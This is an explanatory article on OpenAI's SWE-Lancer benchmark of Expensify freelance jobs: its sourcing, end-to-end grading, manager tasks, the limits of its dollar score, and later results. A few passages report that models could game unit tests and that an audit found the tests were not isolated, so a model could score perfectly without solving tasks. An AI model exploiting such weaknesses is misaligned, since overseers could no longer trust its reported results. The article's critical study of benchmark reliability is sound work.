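# SWE-Lancer: OpenAI's benchmark that scores AI coding in freelance dollars

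## What SWE-Lancer is and where its jobs come from

SWE-Lancer is a test of how well AI models do paid programming work, published by OpenAI on 18 February 2025. It consists of more than 1,400 software jobs, worth $1 million in total, from Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers. A model's score is the total price of the jobs it completes, but the actual payouts went to the human freelancers who did the work. At launch the highest scorer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It scored $403,000, according to Expensify, the company that had posted the jobs.

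Samuel Miserendino, Michele Wang, Tejal Patwardhan and Johannes Heidecke, four researchers at OpenAI, wrote the benchmark. In *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (2025), they asked whether the most advanced language models of the day could earn $1 million from real freelance software engineering. They measured performance in money, hoping to help research into the economic impact of AI. It is hard to draw conclusions about wages or jobs from a percentage on a programming exam, and prices paid for finished work seem, at first sight, to make this easier.

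### Coding benchmarks before SWE-Lancer

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers, so researchers can use it to compare models and follow progress over time. In early 2025 the usual benchmark for programming was SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read) written in Python. Each problem began as a report on GitHub, a site where projects keep their code and list its faults, and a programmer later resolved it.

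OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a simple example. Somebody reported that kernS, a function in a mathematics library, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to edit the code. The edited code must then pass two groups of short automated tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed. For kernS, the test runs the function on the input that caused the crash and compares the result with the correct one. The second group passes both before and after a proper repair, so it catches edits that break something else.

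Most of these problems are small. The developers OpenAI recruited to screen them estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a programmer less than fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Models' scores were also rising fast. GPT-4o solved 33.2% in August 2024, and by the following February TechTalks' *Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperforms GPT-4o and o1 in software engineering* (2025) put OpenAI's o3 model at 72%.

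The SWE-Lancer researchers objected to the kind of work used in earlier studies more than to its difficulty. In a passage that eWeek quoted, they wrote that those studies had used self-contained tasks, whereas working engineers "operate across the full technology stack", meaning everything from the buttons on the screen to the databases behind them. They wanted problems from a commercial product, with tests that operate the running application as a user would.

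OpenAI itself stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores a year later. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the problems. Such exposure to a test's answers is called contamination, and SWE-Lancer runs the same risk because its jobs also come from public code.

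OpenAI also uses coding tests under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards. In 2024, SWE-bench Verified was one of several tests it used to track how far models could act on their own. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates that family of models "High" under the policy for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and describes the corresponding safeguards.

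### One company's to-do list

SWE-Lancer's jobs all come from one employer's work on one app. The employer is Expensify, a company best known for software that handles employees' expense reports. Expensify says the benchmark has 1,488 jobs, all taken from its own freelance jobs and public code. OpenAI's announcement says only that the jobs come from Upwork, which could suggest a cross-section of the freelance market.

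Expensify began hiring this way around the end of 2020, when it was rebuilding its app around group chat. In *Introducing new.expensify, open-source financial group chat, built with React Native*, its founder, David Barrett, invited outside developers to read the code, pick a job on Upwork and start. The new app used the same code on phones, in browsers and on desktop computers. Barrett wanted to keep a very small core staff of generalists and add specialist contractors from around the world, as the company had already done with customer support. He also said that Expensify had deliberately left some small bugs unfixed so that newcomers would have something easy to start with. It is unclear whether any of those jobs ended up in SWE-Lancer. The programme is still open to freelancers anywhere, and Expensify promises in *Freelance Opportunities* to pay for any accepted work.

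Only part of Expensify's product is public. A few months into the programme, Puneet Lath, the company's director of research and development, said that it had opened the front end, the part that runs on the user's own device, and kept the server code private (Frontside podcast, *Paying Open Source Contributors with Puneet Lath*). Freelancers ran their own copy of the front end and connected it to Expensify's live servers. The division still held in May 2024, when Expensify's public list of issues had an "Internal" label for work that needed changes to the server interface or that staff had to handle for some other reason. Expensify nevertheless names back-end development among the skills that SWE-Lancer covers. That is hard to reconcile with how the programme worked, unless Expensify means front-end code that exchanges data with the servers.

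### A job from start to finish

One entry, or "issue" in GitHub's terms, from that May 2024 list shows how a job began. It is typical, though it may not be among the 1,488. Its title is "[$250] #announce room should default to 'Admins Only' for posting". The app had a chat room for announcements, and ordinary members should not have been able to post there unless an administrator changed the setting. The $250 was the price of the job. Two labels also mattered to freelancers: "External" meant that an outside contributor could do the work, and "Help Wanted" meant that Expensify was accepting proposals. A matching advertisement goes up on Upwork.

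According to Expensify's *Welcome Contributors!*, an undated guide for newcomers, freelancers first reproduce the fault on their own machines, then write a proposal under the public issue, where rivals can read it. The proposal restates the problem, identifies the root cause down to the file and line number, and describes the change the freelancer would make. It can also include alternatives. Each person may submit one proposal, which must differ from those already posted. Expensify ignores proposals posted before the issue has the "Help Wanted" label.

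An Expensify engineer or a "Contributor+", the company's name for a member of its reviewing team, then picks a proposal. The winner gets a contract on Upwork and only then starts coding.

The company arrived at this order by trial and error. At first, Lath recalled, it hired people straight away and received code nothing like what it had expected. It also tried hiring two people for one job, paying both and keeping the better code, but this created odd incentives. Expensify's own engineers already had to agree on an approach before anyone wrote code, so the company extended that rule to freelancers. Expensify guarantees payment only to the person it hires, so the others may go unpaid for the time they spent on their proposals.

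The freelancer makes the change, tests it on every platform and submits it, with screenshots from each platform, as a pull request (a proposed edit to the official code). A Contributor+ and an Expensify engineer review it. Once they approve, the company merges the edit into the app, tries it on a staging copy and releases it to all users. The freelancer gets paid at least seven days after release, provided nothing has broken.

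### How Expensify set the price

Expensify set the price of each job. Freelancers competed on the quality of their proposals, and the proposal template has no place for a bid. Lath described the opening offer as "$500 or $1,000 or whatever it is depending on the bug", so Expensify was judging each job individually. By May 2024 smaller sums were in use. Two entries on the first page of the issue list, a bug and a new feature, had a price in the title, and both were at $250. That may have been a standard opening price, but two entries are weak evidence.

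What the freelancer finally received could differ from the posted figure. For a time Expensify's contributing guide tied payment to speed, counting from the moment the company assigned the job. On a $250 job the rules worked out like this:

| Outcome | Adjustment | Payment on a $250 job |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within 3 business days | 50% bonus | $375 |
| Merged within 6 business days | none | $250 |
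| Merged within 9 business days | 50% penalty | $125 |
| No pull request within 12 business days | contract ends | nothing |

Under these rules, one freelancer could earn three times as much as another for equally good work at the same posted price. A later, undated edit to the guide deleted the whole schedule.

Before the edit, the merge date could raise or lower the payment. The edit ended that but kept the penalty for regressions, meaning things that worked before the change and stopped working because of it. If a regression was found between the merge and the end of the seventh day after release, the freelancer lost 50% of the payment, and the penalty applied again for each further regression on the same issue. The Contributor+ who had reviewed the code took the same penalty. Payment was then delayed until seven days after the last fix went live.

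OpenAI and Expensify both say the most expensive job was a complex feature priced at $32,000, but OpenAI describes the cheapest jobs as $50 bug fixes and Expensify as $250 ones. Neither explains the difference. One penalty would reduce a $250 job to $125, still well above $50. Expensify once paid $50 to anyone who reported a new bug that it went on to fix, but that payment was for the report rather than the fix, and neither company mentions it when describing SWE-Lancer. The 1,488 jobs total $1 million, an average of about $670 each, so the $32,000 job is far from typical.

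### Two kinds of task, two sets

OpenAI made two kinds of task from this process, each based on a different stage. In a coding task, the model changes the code, as the hired freelancer did. OpenAI calls this an IC SWE task, for "individual contributor software engineer", and grades it by running the app. The Decoder described several of these tasks. A simple one was to stop the app from sending redundant requests to the server. A $1,000 job was to fix profile pictures that did not match from one page to another. One of the harder tasks was to get video playback working on the web, iOS, Android and desktop computers.

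In an SWE Manager task, the model reads the proposals that freelancers submitted for a job and picks one, without writing any code. It succeeds if it picks the proposal that the human decision-maker chose. In one task, about a feature for inserting images on iPhones, the model had to weigh how each proposal handled different clipboard formats, how often it would ask the user for permission, and how closely it matched the way iPhone apps normally behave. OpenAI calls the people who made the original choices hired engineering managers, while Expensify describes them as engineers and Contributor+ reviewers. "Manager" here therefore means someone who selects a technical plan for one job, and has little to do with running a team.

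The full set of 1,488 jobs contains both kinds. OpenAI publicly released part of it, called SWE-Lancer Diamond, so that other researchers could run the test. The release included a Docker image, a software package that recreates the same working environment on any computer. At launch, the Diamond jobs were worth $500,800, about half the total.

OpenAI revised the public data in July 2025, and the revised tasks run offline. The original tasks needed an internet connection to run, which Miserendino and colleagues identified as a primary reason why a model's results varied. OpenAI published updated results with the new data and in its system cards, which report a model's safety and capability tests. Diamond scores from before and after the revision come from different versions of the test, so a difference between them may be partly due to the revision.

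## What counts as completing a job

OpenAI grades both kinds of task automatically because it would be impractical to repeat Expensify's code reviews and week-long wait after release for every attempt by a model.

### A coding task from issue to verdict

According to the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the model is given the text of the issue, including the steps to reproduce the fault and the behaviour Expensify wanted instead. It also gets the app's code from before the freelancer's fix and an instruction to fix the issue.

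The model then works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its commands. Typically the model can search, read and edit the code using a command line and short Python programs. When it has finished, the scorer applies its edits to the app and runs all the tests for that job with Playwright, an open-source library for writing scripts that open pages in a web browser, click buttons, type text and check what appears on the screen. The model cannot see these tests while it works. If its edits pass, it scores the full price of the job, and otherwise nothing. OpenAI's published figures average three runs, with one attempt at each task per run.

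For the $1,000 job about mismatched profile pictures, the test script has to log in, upload profile pictures and interact across accounts, according to The Decoder. Each page might look fine by itself, so a user would notice the fault only after taking similar steps. A model that corrected the picture on one page but left an old one on another would fail if the script visits both pages.

SWE-Lancer gives the model a "user tool" to check its work before submitting, as a programmer fixing that bug would keep opening the app to see whether the pictures matched. The tool rebuilds the app with the model's edits, starts the server and runs a Playwright session. The model can then read what happened, revise its code and try again. In the original set-up, it received the session as a text log and could not see the screenshots, which is a real handicap when the bug is a wrong picture. In Inspect Evals'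 *SWE-Lancer*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, each run takes three to four minutes. The tool in that version performs the same operations as the final scorer but handles the output and logs differently.

### Hand-written tests of the whole app

SWE-bench Verified avoids the expense of writing tests by choosing repairs that already came with them. But a programmer writes those tests to check one particular repair, and they may be unreliable for judging a different one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python package for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values mishandled missing data. The project's test only covered rows missing both values, so an AI-written repair passed even though it raised an error when just one was missing.

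Tests can also be too strict, like the SWE-bench test that required a function name that wasn't in the problem description. End-to-end tests are less prone to this because they check what the app does for a user. Two programmers can fix the profile pictures in different ways, using different names in their code, and both can pass. Expensify also prefers end-to-end tests because, it says, models that memorise patterns can easily game unit tests, which are short tests of individual pieces of code.

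This approach takes a lot of manual work. OpenAI had professional software engineers write the tests for each job, and each suite then went through three independent reviews. The reviews matter because the whole price of a job depends on the test results, and a bad test can be strict enough to fail a correct fix or loose enough to give a model full credit for a broken app.

Even a well-reviewed test checks only the user actions its writer thought of. Zhu and colleagues recommend that end-to-end tests cover every branch of what a user might do, which is difficult for an app that handles both chat and expenses. Expensify cut a freelancer's pay if the change broke something else within a week of release. A model's change can break the same thing and still earn the full price, unless one of the tests covers it.

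End-to-end tests can also give different results on identical code, because a browser, a server and sometimes a network connection all have to work at once. Zhu and colleagues' requirements include safeguards against this. SWE-Lancer had this problem at launch, when its tasks still needed internet access.

### Agreeing with Expensify's reviewers

In a manager task, the model gets the freelancers' proposals and the code from before the fix, then picks a proposal. The benchmark doesn't turn that choice into code, so it doesn't test whether the proposal would have worked.

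Matching Expensify's choice of proposal is a narrower standard than the one for coding tasks, where any change that passes the tests counts. A model that picks a rejected proposal scores nothing, even if that proposal would have fixed the bug.

It is hard to say how often this happens, since Expensify paid for only one proposal per job. The best evidence comes from *SWE-Manager* (2026), in which Tan, Deng and colleagues trained a small model to choose between proposals. They collected 2,852 other issues from public projects by what they describe as SWE-Lancer's own method, finding the person who was paid and tracing that person back to a proposal. They read 339 of the discussions closely to see why reviewers chose the proposals they did.

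In 145 cases, the main reason for the choice was lower risk, for instance a smaller change that was easier to check. In 99, the winning proposal dealt with the cause of the fault more thoroughly. In another 55, the main reason was how well the code would fit the project or how easily others could extend it, and in 26 it was what suited the product. In the remaining 14, speed of delivery broke a tie. The two researchers who sorted the cases agreed on 92% of them before settling their differences. The reasons are mostly sensible engineering ones, but they are reasons for preferring one workable plan to another. Tan and colleagues describe reviewers weighing such points when several proposals could all fix the issue.

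Their sample probably makes the choices look more orderly than they are, because it includes only discussions in which the reviewer gave a clear reason. A model would have the least information to work with in the unexplained decisions it leaves out. In 273 of the 339 cases, the discussion also helped shape the final plan, so the winning proposal was often a starting point for the code that followed.

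A model can also pass a manager task by guessing. Its chance is 50% with two proposals and falls as the number of proposals rises. Tan and colleagues break down the 265 manager tasks in the public Diamond set by number of proposals, which makes it possible to calculate the expected score from guessing. The last column gives the accuracy of their trained model, SWE-Manager-8B.

| Proposals | Tasks | Random guessing | SWE-Manager-8B |
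|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 50% | 74% |
| 3 | 61 | 33% | 62% |
| 4 | 36 | 25% | 47% |
| 5 | 57 | 20% | 51% |
| 6 or more | 72 | 17% at most | 39% |
| All | 265 | 27% at most | 53% |

A model with no skill may score 27% on the manager tasks, whereas a model that edits at random should score close to zero on the coding tasks. GPT-5 picked the right proposal 44% of the time from the text alone, and 47% when it could also read the code. Qwen3-8B, the small model Tan and colleagues started from, was right 35% of the time overall. On tasks with three proposals, it got 18 out of 61 right, slightly worse than chance.

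Training on other reviewers' decisions raised that small model from 35% to 53%, ahead of GPT-5, so reviewers' choices must follow patterns that a model can learn. The model may have become a better judge of engineering plans, or it may have learned what reviewers on these projects tend to like. The benchmark rewards both equally, so I would read a manager score as a rate of agreement with Expensify's reviewers.

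OpenAI reports that its o4-mini models struggled with manager tasks because they did not follow the required answer format. It thinks that better prompting or a better set-up might raise their scores. A low manager score from o4-mini is therefore poor evidence about how well it judges proposals, though the formatting problem still matters to anyone hoping to use it in an automated system.

### What the model does not get to see

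One early critic, who looked through some of the public tasks and posted the results online, thought the coding tasks were unfair to the models, mainly because a model got the issue but none of the comments below it. In all three issues the critic sampled, the comments included design work on the solution. The omission is serious because Expensify's freelancers and reviewers settled on a plan in those comments. The model has to find the cause, choose an approach and write the code with no one to tell it if the approach is wrong.

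The critic also complained that 75% of the issues had screenshots or videos showing the solution, either in the issue itself or in the comments, and that the models could see none of them. The figure needs some caution because the three sampled issues cannot yield 75%, and the critic does not explain what else it is based on. Still, the underlying point seems right. OpenAI's *SWE-Lancer* (2025), the guide that accompanies the public code, offers a separate program for downloading an issue's videos if a model accepts video. Researchers would hardly need it if the videos came with the task.

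Another objection is that the benchmark's jobs were unusually well suited to someone with little knowledge of the company. The critic concluded this because Expensify's staff sometimes discussed whether an issue was self-contained enough to give to an outsider, and kept some work for themselves. The grading can still be fair, but a pass rate of 50% would cover half of the work that Expensify was willing to give to outsiders, and the work it kept in-house could be harder.

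Finally, after a brief look at the tests, which otherwise seemed decent, the critic guessed that models would find ways to pass some of them without properly fixing the fault. In a more systematic audit, reported in July 2025, Zhu and colleagues found a different problem. The benchmark did not fully isolate its tests from the model, so a model could get a perfect score without solving any task. OpenAI states that models could not access the tests in its evaluations, and its internal set-up may differ from the public one. It does not mention the problem in its notes on the July 2025 revision. The audit is not evidence that any published score came from exploiting this weakness.

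OpenAI thinks its results are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolds or ways of drawing out a model's abilities could raise them substantially. OpenAI and its critic therefore largely agree that the missing comments and pictures make the results too low.

In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, the same model's pass rate ranged from 46% to 56% depending on the software and advice around it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, working alone in a simple scaffold, completed 96 of the 198 coding tasks in the revised Diamond set. It completed 110 when three models drafted proposals for each issue and GPT-5 combined them into a plan for it to carry out. The researchers' own small model did equally well in GPT-5's place. Some of the gain may simply come from the additional computing. A plan also did not always help, as Gemini 3 Flash completed only 92 tasks when it had to follow a single proposal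 selected by the small model instead of a merged plan.

If the tests accept bad repairs, a score may not be a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's argument addresses missing information, which lowers scores. I have not seen an estimate of how much weak tests raise scores on SWE-Lancer.

### The July 2025 revision and an outside rebuild

OpenAI's revision of 17 July 2025 let the tasks run offline and, according to OpenAI, fixed several faults that had affected the dollar results. The maximum payout on the Diamond set is now $453,800, about 9% less than the $500,800 at launch. OpenAI does not list the faults or say which jobs account for the $47,000 difference. It also recalculated the results in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, which had come out three months earlier.

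A score of $200,000 is 40% of the original Diamond set's total but 44% of the revised set's lower total, so a model's percentage can rise without the model improving.

Researchers outside OpenAI also have difficulty repeating its results, because the launch scores came from an internal scaffold and OpenAI warns that the public version may not be exactly the same. They can instead run the tasks with the UK AI Security Institute's rebuild, which uses the institute's own testing software. It can record a video and a step-by-step trace of each Playwright session, so a researcher can watch a failed test and judge whether the model or the test caused the failure.

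Inspect Evals lists 463 tasks in the revised set, 198 for coding and 265 for managers. It runs 460 of them, leaving out three coding tasks because of unspecified problems. Those three had been through OpenAI's reviews and remained in the revised set.

The institute has also published partial reruns with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model completed 1 of 19 coding tasks (5%), compared with 8% in OpenAI's launch results, and got 46 of 100 manager tasks right, compared with 37%. These reruns are compatible with OpenAI's figures but too small to confirm them. A model with a true pass rate of 8% would complete one or two of 19 coding tasks on average. With only 100 manager tasks, the nine-point difference could be due to chance, and the data and the scaffold had also changed between the two runs.

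## What the dollar score measures

Inspect Evals reports both the dollars a model earns and its pass rate, the share of tasks it completes. Both numbers come from the same results, but one model can earn more than another while having a lower pass rate.

Call the price of task *i* pᵢ, and let sᵢ be 1 if the model completes the task and 0 if it fails. For a set of *n* tasks:

dollars earned = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

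pass rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Take a set of four jobs, three at $250 and one at $8,000. They are worth $8,750 in total.

| Jobs completed | Pass rate | Dollars earned | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three $250 jobs | 75% | $750 | 8.6% |
| The $8,000 job | 25% | $8,000 | 91.4% |

A model's share of the money equals its pass rate multiplied by the average price of the jobs it completed, divided by the average price of all the jobs. The four jobs average $2,187.50, so a model that completes only $250 jobs earns a share of the money much smaller than its pass rate. The two are equal when the completed jobs have the same average price as the whole set.

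### A higher pass rate and less money

In OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the version with the highest coding pass rate also earned less than another version. That version of o3, which passed 55% of the coding tasks, could browse the web and had been trained by OpenAI not to refuse requests. It earned $76,250, while the version OpenAI was preparing to release earned $86,100 without web access.

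The card's text does not specify whether these sums include manager tasks. They almost certainly cover only coding tasks, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists $86K for o3 on the Diamond set's coding tasks.

If so, the browsing version completed about 109 of the 198 coding tasks, at an average price of $700. The release version completed no more than that, so the average price of its completed tasks was at least $790. It did better on expensive jobs, but this may have been luck, because with only three runs a single large job can greatly change a model's average earnings per run. Mishra (2025), in *OpenAI's SWE-Lancer Benchmark*, lists the job of adding video playback to the app at $16,000. If that job is among the Diamond coding tasks, completing it in just one of the three runs would add $5,333 to a model's average earnings, more than half of the $9,850 gap between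 the two versions.

A $250 job completed in one run adds $83. The dollar score is therefore much noisier than the pass rate, where every task counts the same. In the card, OpenAI explains how it calculates margins of error for pass rates, but not for dollar scores.

### Full price for choosing a proposal

A manager task is scored at the full price of the job. If a model picks the same proposal as Expensify's reviewer for an $8,000 job, its score rises by $8,000, even though Expensify paid that money to the freelancer who wrote, tested and delivered the code.

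These tasks hold most of the money. Mishra gives the division for the full set, from which the averages follow:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Total price | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 764 | $414,775 | $543 |
| Manager | 724 | $585,225 | $808 |

Manager tasks make up 49% of the set and 59% of its value. Their share of a model's score can be higher, because models tend to do better on them. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 completed 20% of the coding tasks in the original Diamond set, earning $41,625, and 44% of the manager tasks, earning $144,500. So 78% of its $186,125 total came from choosing between plans that people had written.

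A model that cannot write code could also earn a substantial amount by guessing at random on the manager tasks. Guessing should get up to 27% of the Diamond manager tasks right. If the full set has a similar mix of proposals, and expensive jobs do not attract more of them, guessing would earn up to about $158,000 on the full set, which is 39% of the $403,000 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at launch.

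A total that combines coding and management tasks is therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement avoids this problem by reporting only the dollars earned on coding tasks.

### From a price to economic value

OpenAI writes in the o3 card that dollars earned are not an estimate but "the true amount of money previously paid" to freelancers. Without further assumptions, these prices don't show how difficult the work was, how much human labour the model could save, or how much it could add to the economy.

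The dollar score is an imperfect measure of the going rate for the work the model does. For manager tasks, the dollar amounts were never the going rate for that work. The description fits coding tasks much better, though OpenAI does not explain how it treated bonuses and penalties that could make a freelancer's payment differ from the posted price. All the prices also come from one buyer, and another company might have offered half or twice as much for the same repair.

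**Difficulty.** Mishra writes that the payouts provide "a natural difficulty gradient". This seems partly right, because harder jobs usually take longer and good freelancers will ignore an offer that is too low. Expensify could also raise the price of a job that stayed open, which would correct some prices it had set too low.

A job can stay open for reasons other than difficulty. It may be tedious, the description may be confusing, or the few people who know that part of the app may be busy. Suppose Expensify posts two equally difficult bugs at $250. Somebody takes one on the first day, while the other stays open until the price reaches $1,000. In SWE-Lancer, the second bug counts four times as much as the first.

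The o3 results are weak evidence of a loose link between price and difficulty. The coding tasks that the browsing version completed averaged $700, compared with $980 for all tasks in the revised Diamond set, but the $980 includes manager tasks, which are more expensive on average in the full set. A task that is difficult for a person may be easy for a model, and vice versa. For example, part of the price of a feature that has to work on four platforms pays for the patience needed to test it on each one.

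The dollar score can overstate the labour a model would save, because the freelancer's payment covers more than the code. Expensify's contributor guide, *Getting Started*, tells freelancers to post progress updates every weekday during review, respond promptly to feedback and make the changes reviewers ask for. They can also ask questions under the issue if the job is unclear. A model taking SWE-Lancer does none of this. As Mishra notes, it cannot ask for clarification, and it has no client to satisfy after it submits its edits. Even if its code passes the tests, someone at Expensify would still have to do the rest of the freelancer's job or build a system to do it.

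A task's price leaves out the time that losing freelancers spend on their proposals. A model good enough to replace the whole contest would save that time too.

The prices are also hard to convert into hours. A $1,000 job is ten hours of work at $100 an hour but forty hours at $25, and Expensify hires from all over the world. Estimating how much working time a model could save requires a record of how long the jobs took.

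SWE-Lancer adds up the prices of the tasks a model completes successfully and subtracts nothing for failures or for the cost of running the model. Running a model can be cheap. At release, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A job that used two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would have cost $3.50.

Checking the model's work costs more than running the model. The benchmark's hidden tests immediately identify good repairs, but a company with a new bug has no such tests unless it pays someone to write them, so an engineer must review the model's code. Suppose each review takes an hour and costs $60, and the model gets one job in four right. On average, the company pays $254 for four attempts and four reviews to get one good repair that a freelancer would have done for $250. If the model gets 80% right,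 the average cost falls to about $79.

The comparison is a little unfair to the model because Expensify's staff also review freelancers' code. Still, it shows why an employer can care more about a pass rate than a dollar total. Two models could each earn $50,000, one by completing most of the cheap jobs it attempts and the other by completing a few expensive jobs and failing many others. An employer would find the first far easier to use. Mishra lists comparing freelancers' payouts with the cost of running models as future research.

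What Expensify paid for a repair also differs from what the repair was worth. The company presumably expected it to be worth at least the price, but it could be worth much more if the bug was driving customers away, or almost nothing if hardly anyone used the feature.

Prices would also fall if AI could do these jobs cheaply. Suppose a model and its reviewer could reliably complete a $250 job for $79. Competition would push the price down towards $79. At that price, Expensify would save $171 and the freelancer would lose $250 of income. How much the economy gained from the freed time would depend on what the freelancer did next. Counting each such job as $250 of economic value from AI would be wrong, because that price was set when only people could do the work.

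The benefit could also be larger than the savings on existing jobs. Expensify might have many small bugs that are worth $100 to fix, which it would not post at $250 but would fix at $79. SWE-Lancer cannot include these jobs because nobody ever paid for them.

Miserendino and colleagues hoped only that the benchmark would help research on the economic impact of AI. Expensify goes further, describing it as "mapping AI performance to real economic value", which could help predict how automation will change software careers. The prices are a useful starting point, but such a prediction would also require the number of similar jobs in the economy, the time they take people, the cost of supervising models, and some idea of how buyers respond when prices fall.

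### Other ways to tie tests to paid work

A cheaper version of SWE-Lancer shows how easily a dollar score can lose its connection to real money. In *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, Noever and McKee (2025) took about 9,000 data-analysis jobs advertised on Freelancer.com, another freelance hiring site, and turned them into 1,115 short programming problems, each with up to four automatic test cases. For example, a job titled "Data Entry - 2" could become a request for a Python script that reads and processes an Excel file.

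They priced each problem using a statistical model rather than actual payments. They trained the model to predict a job's advertised price from its five main skill tags, such as "excel" or "machine learning". On jobs held back from training, it explained about 65% of the variation in price. They then added up the predicted prices of the problems that an AI model solved.

| Model | Reported earnings |
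|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $1.52 million |
| GPT-4o-mini | $1.49 million |
| Qwen 2.5 | $1.33 million |
| Mistral | $0.70 million |

Noever and McKee's dollar figures are inconsistent. They report an average price of $306 and a total value of roughly $1.6 million, but 1,115 problems at $306 each come to only about $341,000. Claude 3.5 Haiku's reported earnings are more than four times that amount. Until someone explains the difference, the dollar amounts are unusable, although the ranking of the models may still be right.

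Noever and McKee simplified the jobs so that a model could solve each one in a single session from the prompt alone. In one case, a request to build a machine-learning method into a phone app could become a request for just the algorithm. But the predicted price comes from the tags of the original job, so a model can earn the price of a whole project by solving a small piece of it. This helps explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and fast model, could earn 95% of the stated total when the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about 40% on SWE-Lancer.

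Revelo, a company with its own index of coding ability, has a version with 20 jobs from Upwork, Freelancer and two other sources. It includes the amount the client paid for each job but counts every job equally in the score, so one $16,000 job can't outweigh dozens of others. With only 20 jobs, though, each one moves the pass rate by five percentage points.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on whole freelance projects and uses human judges, so it can include jobs that no script could grade. A judge can reject an ugly animation or a design that ignores half the client's brief. A whole project is also closer to what a client buys than a change to existing code is, so a success is better evidence that the system could replace the person hired. But human judging is slower and more expensive than running a Playwright script,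 and judges can disagree.

OpenAI took another approach in GDPval, where experts compare AI work with human work on the same task. The result depends on the relative quality of the work rather than on what one buyer paid. It still doesn't directly measure labour saved. If experts prefer the human version, the AI version might need two minutes of corrections or might have to be thrown away, and that difference would matter a great deal to an employer.

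MIT researchers addressed that point more directly in a study whose preliminary findings Fortune (2026) reported. They ran 41 models on more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks from a range of occupations, and people with experience in those occupations scored the results, partly to find out how often a manager would accept the work without edits. According to Fortune, the models usually met a minimum standard but struggled to produce good work unless a person improved it. An employer would have to subtract the time spent on those improvements from any saving, and neither a pass rate nor a sum of past job prices includes that time.

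## What the scores show about coding ability

In February 2025, the best model OpenAI tested completed just over a quarter of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks. A year later, an OpenAI model completed 81% of the coding tasks in the Diamond set. Models clearly became much better at this kind of work, but the two scores come from different versions of the test, and the answers were more likely to be in the later model's training data.

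### The launch results

At launch, OpenAI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its own GPT-4o and o1. It ran o1, which reasons at length before answering, at high effort. The Decoder reported that Claude completed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the manager tasks. Claude earned 41.5% of the money available on the Diamond set ($208,050 of $500,800) and 40.3% of the $1 million available on the full set. On the full set, o1 came second with $380,000 and GPT-4o third with roughly $300,000, according to *SWE-Lancer*, an article in the Ben's Bites newsletter.

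The dollar totals make the models look more alike than they were. GPT-4o earned about three-quarters as much as Claude but completed only 8% of the coding tasks, less than a third of Claude's rate. It came much closer to Claude on the manager tasks, which carry most of the money, getting 37% right. Random guessing can get up to 27% of the Diamond manager tasks right, so neither model's manager score was very impressive.

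The models often found the faulty code but then failed to work out why it was faulty or to repair it completely. eWeek described the models as better at fixing bugs than at understanding what causes them. This would have been a serious weakness on an actual Expensify job, because a freelancer has to identify the root cause to win the contract. However, freelancers could also read comments that the models were not given.

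Miserendino and colleagues concluded that the leading models still could not solve most of the tasks. This stopped being true for coding tasks within months, when one version of o3 passed 55%.

### Later scores

The table gives OpenAI's later results on coding tasks. The first two are from OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) and the rest from its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). Codex is OpenAI's coding product, and Codex models are specialised for programming. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model thinks.

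| Model | Score published | Reasoning effort | Coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | High | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Extra high | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | Extra high | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | February 2026 | Extra high | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Extra high | 81.4% |

If OpenAI ran all 198 coding tasks in the revised Diamond set, GPT-5.3-Codex completed about 161 of them. This is a huge improvement on the launch results, probably too large to come mostly from changes in the test. Its exact size is uncertain because Claude's 26.2% comes from the original tasks, and the July 2025 revision may have made some tasks that models failed at launch easier to pass.

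GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 13.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex, or about 27 more tasks. This gain also has more than one possible cause. Max ran at a higher reasoning effort, and OpenAI let it use "compaction". A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. With compaction, a model nearing that limit discards most of its history, keeps the important parts and continues.

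This could matter a lot on SWE-Lancer, where a model may have to read a large app's code and the logs from several browser sessions. Max's gain over GPT-5.1-Codex was much smaller on two other programming tests, at 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers command-line tasks. However, OpenAI reports in the model's system card that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried compaction on its own tasks and did not find that Max performed significantly better. METR had only a short time to test it. OpenAI's comparison has no result for Max at high effort or without compaction, so the effects of effort and compaction can't be separated from improvements in the model itself.

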